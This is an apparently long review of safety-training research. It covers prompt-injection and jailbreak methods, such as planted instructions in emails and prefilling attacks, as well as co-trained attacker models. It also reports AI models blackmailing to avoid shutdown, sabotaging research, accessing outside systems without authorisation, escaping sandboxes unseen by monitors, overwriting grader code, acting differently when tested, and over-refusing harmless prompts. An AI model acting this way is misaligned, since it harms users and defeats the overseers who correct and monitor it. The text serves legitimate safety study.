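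Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain made it more harmful, possibly because R1-70B, which wrote SafeChain's answers, was less safe than Qwen3-8B. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-70B answered only 55% of StrongREJECT's prompts safely, while in Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to about 5% of prompts. Filtering out unsafe answers may still leave a general readiness to help in the rest.

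OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe may not come entirely from fresh sampling. OPSA also gives the copy an instruction to help with harmless prompts, while ThinkSafe samples those answers without one. Lee and colleagues ran a closer comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, using ThinkSafe's own refusal instruction for both stored refusals and corrections to fresh answers:

| Training | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
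|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| Corrections to fresh answers | 28.9% | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe, held close to the original model on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5 | 3.5 |

Here fresh sampling brought only a small gain and took twelve times as long. ThinkSafe with an added divergence term for harmless prompts did better than fresh sampling on safety and almost as well on reasoning. The result comes from one small model, and ThinkSafe's instruction may have been too mild for the copy to offer much correction, but it suggests that a careful choice of instruction and loss could achieve much of what OPSA does in less time.

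Fresh sampling helped most against prefilling attacks, which supply the opening of a harmful answer. Mean attack success fell from 14.3% with ThinkSafe to 3.6% with OPSA on the smaller DeepSeek model, and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen3-1.7B. This makes sense because OPSA trains the student to refuse even after it has begun to comply, while ThinkSafe's stored refusals contain few examples of this. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts.

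A low average attack success rate can also hide weaknesses. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time, yet at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the harmful behaviours tested. With ThinkSafe, the figures were 1.4% and 90.6%.

### On-Policy Consistency Training

OPSA adds an instruction to the copy's prompt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) mostly do the opposite and remove whatever misleads the model. In their training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the student answers a multiple-choice question that includes a remark such as "I think it's B", where B is incorrect. The frozen copy scores the student's answer using a prompt without the remark. For jailbreaks, the student is given the disguised request and the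 copy gets the plain one, which it normally refuses.

At each token $y_t$ of the student's answer, training reduces

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the misleading material and $x$ is the prompt without it. If the remark raises the probability of answering "B" from 0.1 to 0.6, then $\delta_t$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes "B" less likely. If the remark makes no difference, $\delta_t$ is zero. The SFT comparison uses the same prompts but trains the student to reproduce answers that the copy wrote in advance.

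On 6,000 test prompts built from 2,000 questions, three models chose a wrong answer the user had suggested 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The models sometimes choose the same wrong answer even when the user hasn't suggested it. Subtracting those errors leaves 9.7% before training, 5.5% after SFT and 2.4% after on-policy training, so the relative improvement is larger than it appears from the raw rates.

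For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others. Both methods stopped nearly all fixed jailbreaks, so the researchers also trained an attacker model against each defended model. An attack counted as successful if any of 40 attempts at a request worked. The paper's abstract, introduction and discussion are inconsistent about how SFT performed, so the table uses the paper's detailed results. The other columns are scores on a science test (GPQA), a maths test (MATH-500) and an instruction-following test (IFEval).

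| Model and training | Adaptive attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
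| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, SFT | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On-policy training gave much better protection on the two Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two methods tied at zero, but the SFT version had lost almost all its abilities. Its GPQA score was far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

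On-policy training also reduced Qwen3-8B's scores, by about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500. The comparison with SFT is weakened by the jailbreak experiments, where SFT used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain some of its losses. A lower rate might have preserved more of the models' abilities, though perhaps with less protection.

Han and colleagues' third test gives the copy extra information instead of removing any. When a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, the copy's prompt includes a warning that uncut cherry tomatoes are unsafe for children under two. The student has to raise the danger unprompted. In subject areas absent from training, on-policy training did better than SFT on two of three models and about as well on the third. The copy was told to answer the question as well as give the warning, but in the printed example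 the trained student begins by declining to suggest a recipe.

### What sampled corrections cannot reach

These methods can only bring out behaviour that the copy already shows under some prompt. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may fail on base models, which have had no safety training. If a model complies even when told to refuse, its copy can't generate the refusals needed to correct it.

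A model can benefit from fresh sampling even when a different model provides the corrections. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safe behaviour during its initial training, to correct SmolLM2-1.7B, which had not. Having SafeLM score SmolLM2's own answers worked better than training SmolLM2 on SafeLM's answers, which could leave it less safe than ordinary safety training did.

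OPSA still needs prompts from outside the model. It uses SafeChain's, each of which must be labelled harmful or harmless, so it inherits any gaps in that collection. It does seem to need fewer prompts than ThinkSafe. With a tenth of the SafeChain data, it still led by 8.3 points on Fu and colleagues' combined safety score for Qwen3-0.6B. But people or other models still have to choose which harms the prompts cover, and that choice matters even more when the set is small.

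A failure that the model never samples also goes uncorrected. Some of Han and colleagues' ready-made jailbreaks didn't work on the untrained models, so they generated new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had one that worked. OPSA has a slight advantage because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Even when the student refuses, training can lower the small probability of starting with "Sure". But it can't correct anything that would have come after "Sure", because the student never wrote it.

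Self-generated data is also risky if the target model is misaligned in ways its developers haven't noticed. Its answers may contain subtle patterns that pass its traits on to any model trained on them, even if each answer passes a filter. A capable model might plant such patterns deliberately. ThinkSafe trains directly on the model's own answers. OPSA samples fresh text, but its corrections come from a copy of the model with the same traits. Both methods keep the student close to the original model, which helps preserve its abilities but could also preserve a hidden fault that the refusal instruction doesn't suppress.

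Developers have to weigh this risk against the damage that avoiding the model's own text can do. Training on another model's answers can remove planted misbehaviour but often damages other abilities. In experiments with deliberately backdoored models, a little training afterwards on the original model's own answers often restored those abilities without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. These experiments did not test a model that tried to poison its own training data.

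### Whether the correction lasts

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its safety training, and this can undo the training even when the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues suggest that stock refusals are easy to lose because they are so unlike the model's usual output. They call such a refusal an outlier mode, meaning that the model assigns the text a low probability and produces nearly the same text whatever the request. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless requests appeared in about 1% of the answers to them.

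To test this, they trained models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with different kinds of safe answers, plus 9,000 harmless examples, then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that drew harmful answers before and after this second round.

| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
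| Ordinary replies from an instruction-tuned version | 46.5% → 63.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| Natural replies explaining the harm | 28.8% → 58.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural replies were the safest at both points. But Qwen lost slightly more of its safety with natural replies (29.9 points) than with stock refusals (25.6), and the version trained on natural replies ended up safer only because it started safer. Llama's results fit the theory better, since it lost 25.5 points with natural replies and 38 with stock refusals.

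Within each model, safe answers that the original model found less probable were correlated with larger losses (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67). The correlation fell to 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the results, and making the answers more probable stopped helping once their perplexity was below about 3. The probability of the answers therefore explains only part of how well the safety training lasts.

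Zhang and colleagues stress that a target model's own replies aren't necessarily natural. The instruction-tuned models' refusals were often formulaic, and the researchers had to use mild jailbreaks to get more varied replies from some of the models. Formulaic refusals could also be a problem for OPSA, whose refusal instruction asks for "a brief, clear refusal only". ThinkSafe's refusals include reasoning about the request and might hold up better under later fine-tuning, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues test this in their main comparisons.

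The closest available evidence comes from preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt from the target model and used DPO to favour those that were both safe and helpful. After further fine-tuning, the three models they tested gave harmful answers 2 to 4 percentage points less often than models trained on a standard dataset's pairs. Harmful rates were still between 46% and 84%, so choosing answers from the model's own samples did little to make its safety training last.

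## Attacks written by a model trained against the target

On-policy correction takes its harmful answers from the target model, but its prompts still come from a fixed collection. Developers can instead train a second language model to write prompts that the target model currently handles badly.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) showed that a model could find such failures in bulk. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the test questions. Prompted with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, Gopher generated 500,000 questions. A classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive.

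Perez and colleagues proposed training the chatbot on these failures but didn't do it. They suggested making each offensive reply less likely, as unlearning does. They also suggested training the attacker and the chatbot together, so that the attacker keeps finding failures and the chatbot keeps learning to avoid them.

### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI has since done this on a large scale. GPT-Red, an attacker model announced in July 2026, took about as much computation to train as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Most of its training concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the instructions of a user or developer through text from an untrusted source. For example, an AI agent that reads a customer's email might find a planted instruction to send private files elsewhere. A smaller part concerns jailbreaks.

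In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model and a defender model together. In each round, the system gives the defender a task, such as searching a company's files, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a password. It also limits where the attacker can write, often to a single search result or email. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, reads the response and revises. The system discards these trial runs and inserts only the final version into the defender's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

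The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, which discourages it from abandoning the task. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Training pushes the attacker to raise this score and the defender to lower it by refusing or answering safely.

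An attacker rewarded only for success could learn to cheat, so invalid attacks get no reward. Programs and language models check that an attack stays within the limits of what a real attacker could change, and sometimes that its format and length are suitable. For jailbreaks, one filter rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information. Another rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

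The attacker generates the prompt, but the current defender generates the harmful answer, so that answer is strictly on-policy.

### Why fixed prompts go stale

Reinforcement learning can correct a failure only if the model sometimes fails. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how far its reward $r$ is from the group's average:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

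where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If every answer gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

Suppose the defender fails on a prompt with probability $p$, each answer either passes or fails, and each group has eight answers. The group contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 0.3, 8% when $p$ is 0.01, and less than 1% when $p$ is 0.001. The defender therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of prompts as it improves. An attacker that finds new weaknesses supplies prompts on which the defender still fails fairly often.

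A weak attacker can cause the same problem from the start. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender in alternation. If the attacker hadn't been trained beforehand, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Attacks from WildJailbreak then succeeded against the finished defender 32.1% of the time, compared with 21.8% when the attacker had been trained beforehand. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

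Removing a model's safeguards isn't enough to make it a good attacker, apparently because getting another model to write harmful answers is a different skill from writing them. In single-message attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 25.5% of HarmBench's behaviours, and the ordinary version succeeded on 33%. Training the ordinary version as an attacker raised its success rate to 79.5%.

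In smaller experiments with GPT-Red's training method, Wallace and colleagues found that, as expected, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions, while later ones imitated the defender's reasoning. The researchers also trained defenders against two fixed attackers, one of which could test its attacks before submitting them. The defender trained against the attacker that kept learning improved fastest and became the most robust.

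However, OpenAI didn't include GPT-5.6, the model it released to users, in this loop. It trained GPT-Red against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. The bad answers still came from GPT-5.6 itself. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for several previous releases, so for released models the attacker adapts between releases rather than throughout a single model's training.

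### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on indirect injections, which arrive in material the model reads while working. It trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all the tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. The tests were demanding, partly because OpenAI had selected the attacks that worked most often.

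When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. None of the human-written attacks from the same competition worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it, so a person attacking GPT-5.6 directly might do better.

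The largest improvement was against direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against attackers like GPT-Red. The two models differ in many other ways, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole improvement. All these results concern prompt injection, so they don't show whether the training made GPT-5.6 better at refusing harmful requests.

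GPT-Red's large lead over human red-teamers in the competition's scenarios seems to come partly from testing its attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test attacks first. GPT-Red did even better, so its training helped too.

The effect on harmless requests is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the company tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and general ability and found its normal capabilities unaffected. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for over-refusal, so outsiders can't tell whether it increased slightly.

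### Changing attackers compared with fixed ones

Two academic and industry experiments with smaller models do give figures. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. It wins if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the game produces negative examples of over-refusal as well as of harmful answers. A further reward encourages the attacker to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

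The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also had SFT on ordinary helpful answers. Do Anything Now is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, Do Anything Now | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
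| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Changing attacker | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Training against the changing attacker gave better protection than training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak but not on Do Anything Now, and over-refusal remained low. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training, so it is the less independent of the two tests. The fixed-prompt model seems to have been trained only on those plain requests, so some of the advantage could come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker was learning.

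An experiment at Meta separates these two effects better. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but not to become more effective. It still rewrote each request, so the main difference was whether the attacker improved. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against each attacker:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, Do Anything Now | Attack success, HarmBench |
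|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 16.6% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Changing attacker | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training against rewritten requests of any kind. Letting the attacker learn roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. A developer with little computing power could therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed attacker.

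The Meta experiment also suggests that examples can be too current. The researchers normally sampled prompts and answers from a moving average of each model's recent versions. When they sampled from the latest versions instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. They suggest that the averaging kept each model from adjusting too much to the other's latest changes.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the target model. In the Meta experiment, training with a changing attacker raised the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused from zero to 5.6%, and the share that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 1.2% to 30.1%. Llama's refusals on XSTest fell slightly, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the problem. In Liu and colleagues' version, the same Llama model refused 6.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts when it reasoned privately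 before answering, but 47.2% when it didn't.

Training mostly preserved ordinary abilities, but conversational quality depended on including SFT on helpful answers. When Liu and colleagues left out the SFT, Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9 to 21.0. With it, the score was 38.1. However, the model was safer without the SFT.

### When the attacker repeats itself

In theory, this kind of game can make a defender safe against every prompt. Liu and colleagues proved this for a game in which the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could use it every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

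The proof doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium. It also assumes the attacker will find and use any remaining weakness, but real attackers often settle on a few tricks that work. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when they used reinforcement learning to make their question writer more effective. The trained question writer drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A defender trained on those questions might learn little beyond how to respond to questions about invisibility.

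The remedy for repetitive questions was to penalise the attacker for drifting from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries, but they drew fewer offensive replies than the repetitive questions did. The penalty therefore preserves variety by limiting how much the attacker can learn.

A changing defender can also force the attacker to vary its attacks, because a trick stops working once the defender learns to resist it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

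But self-play doesn't always prevent repetition. In early experiments at OpenAI, attackers trained with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though that defender was learning too. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had tailored them. The researchers judged the variety of the finished model's attacks mainly by reading examples, so there is limited evidence that training against many defenders solved the problem.

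Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same tendency in their attacker and tried two methods that keep its choice of tokens varied. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can word the same strategy in thousands of ways, so varied tokens don't guarantee varied strategies.

This narrowness may explain why their defender's protection was uneven. Training against the larger of their two attackers reduced the attack success rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on Do Anything Now. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks whose strategy differs from recent ones, or giving the attacker several different sets of instructions. They also suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which would cover some approaches the attacker has stopped trying.

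## Misbehaviour too rare to sample

Training a model on its own failures works only if the failures happen. An attacker can provoke some of them, but a model may misbehave so rarely that its developers never see an example during training.

If each answer is a failure with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that $n$ answers contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

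When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a developer who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The developer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about a million to collect 100. In GRPO with groups of eight answers, about one group in 1,250 would contain a failure. Yet a product that handled a million conversations a day would fail about 100 times daily.

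### Staging the situation

A failure can be rare because the situation that provokes it is rare. If the situation arises in a share $q$ of conversations, and the model fails in a share $r$ of those, the overall failure rate is $qr$. If $q$ is 1 in 5,000 and $r$ is one half, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If a developer writes the situation into the prompt, the failure rate rises to $r$, and about half of the samples contain the failure.

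Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much the rate of misbehaviour can depend on the situation. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. A search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the four known incidents and no others as severe, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, probably because few of those transcripts gave the model an opportunity to misbehave in this way.

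Staging the right situation helps less if the model seldom fails in it. Developers can then start the failure themselves and see whether the model continues it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no case of a model sabotaging research unprompted. But when the sabotage was already under way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These samples are much easier to collect, though they come from a point the model might never reach by itself.

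### Anthropic's dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

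The researchers mainly blame a gap in the earlier safety data, which consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar scenario, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Another is that reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour somewhat faster when tool definitions and more varied system prompts were added to ordinary harmful requests, even though the tools were useless for the task.

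The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests, each with a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then ran SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not behaved unethically. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even less well.

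Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed it before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. The resulting answers reasoned about values more often, whereas the earlier ones tended to ignore the unethical option.

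| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, answers that reason about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. When the researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, the results were similar.

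In the last row, the person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, a power grid's automated defences need human approval to affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The grid's security architect asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a number because the people who run the grid should decide it, then suggests asking what caused an earlier blackout, preparing some responses for approval in advance, and first allowing automation where its effects are easy to reverse.

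This dataset matched the largest set of dilemmas with 28 times less text, although its examples look much less like the tests. Most of its value came from the last step of production, when Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the full dataset's rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

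### The same author with better answers

The 18-point difference comes from what the developers had Claude Sonnet 4 do before they saved its answer. It can't come from replacing the target model with another author, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the weak and the strong versions of the advice. This qualifies the case for training on a model's own samples. Ordinary samples from the target model may suit its style and protect its abilities, but they can teach very little even when the behaviour in them is correct.

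Similarly, ThinkSafe found that Qwen3-8B's own safe answers helped only when the model wrote them under an instruction to refuse. An instruction alone worked well for the dilemmas, but the unrevised advice was also written with an added instruction and hardly helped. Perhaps a tempting situation gives the model something to reason about, whereas it can answer a request for advice competently while barely touching on values.

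Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action itself. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer can also make it clearer, more thorough and more consistent with the rest of the dataset. A stricter test would be to rewrite the answers to the same standard without the ethical reasoning. The researchers also don't compare Claude's rewritten answers with equally careful ones from people or another company's model, and they don't report how each dataset affected over-refusal.

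This SFT used transcripts of good conduct in tempting situations and didn't penalise any bad answers, including the misbehaviour that the model had shown in 22% of the tests. Anthropic has also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, where sampled misbehaviour can be penalised, and reports similar effects without giving figures. At 22%, the bad answers are common enough that the side effects of penalising unlikely text shouldn't be a serious problem, so demonstrations and penalties could be compared directly.

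### Lower scores on the test than in the audit

Training on dilemmas that resemble the test lowered the measured rate of blackmail and sabotage, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Such training can also leave the developer with a model that is about as misaligned as before and a test that no longer detects it. On an older version of Anthropic's audit, the model trained on the advice dataset had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared.

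Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment with the advice data is better evidence.

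### When the model suspects a test

Developers can sample realistic failures from staged dilemmas only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes act differently when they are being monitored. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, developers get no failures to correct, and training on its good answers may mainly reinforce good behaviour in tests.

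A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make misbehaviour much rarer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

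A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. Some of the failures a developer samples from such tests may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the task.

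A model's failures can be harmful even when it believes the situation is simulated. In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

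Collecting failures from real use would avoid the artificial setting, but developers have to notice them first. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards off, and it declined to try in 64% of runs. Failures collected through a monitor like this would underrepresent the hardest ones to detect.

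### Teaching character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model predicts an AI will be like, without showing it particular dilemmas. They generated documents resembling ordinary web text, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. They trained a base model on these documents before training it to chat.

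Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The starting rates are higher than in the dilemma experiments because these models had received little safety training and the figures cover only blackmail, so they can't be compared fairly with the results for the advice data. Still, the documents required about 100 times as much text as the advice data and left much more misbehaviour. The documents' advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning, and their effects added to those of the other methods.

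The instructions for writing the documents required any quotation from Claude or another real model to follow the constitution, because Anthropic worried that models could learn from examples of misbehaviour "that this is how they behave".

### Whether a warning can teach the behaviour

The worry has some basis. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the descriptions had only said that Pangolin speaks German.

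In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tried this with bad behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set of documents describing a world in which Claude often does this and another describing a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking and used the relevant words about equally often, but neither demonstrated it. The researchers trained several models on each set and gave them tasks that invited reward hacking. The table shows the results for the largest model in the main series and for a separate model, Haiku.

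| Documents | Largest model, reward hacking | Largest model, reasoning about reward | Haiku, reward hacking | Haiku, reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude often does it | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude never does it | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A warning can discourage an action and still encourage the thinking behind it. Documents that described the behaviour as typical of Claude roughly doubled it, while documents that denied this reduced it slightly. But the denials also made the largest model reason more about how to maximise its reward. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the denials argued that following the user's intent is the best way to get a high reward.

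A much rarer failure also became more common: in a programming test, Haiku tried to overwrite the code that graded its answers in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.09% with the documents that described reward hacking as typical. More realistic safety training afterwards brought this back to zero or close to it, though some milder effects remained. The experiment used 150 million tokens on Claude's supposed reward hacking, repeated three times, which is far more text than a few warnings in a safety dataset would contain.

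*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea from the beginning of training. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added about 1% of artificial documents to the ordinary text, showing AIs in high-stakes situations choosing a harmful action for one version and rejecting it for the other. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, having generated matching documents for only some of them.

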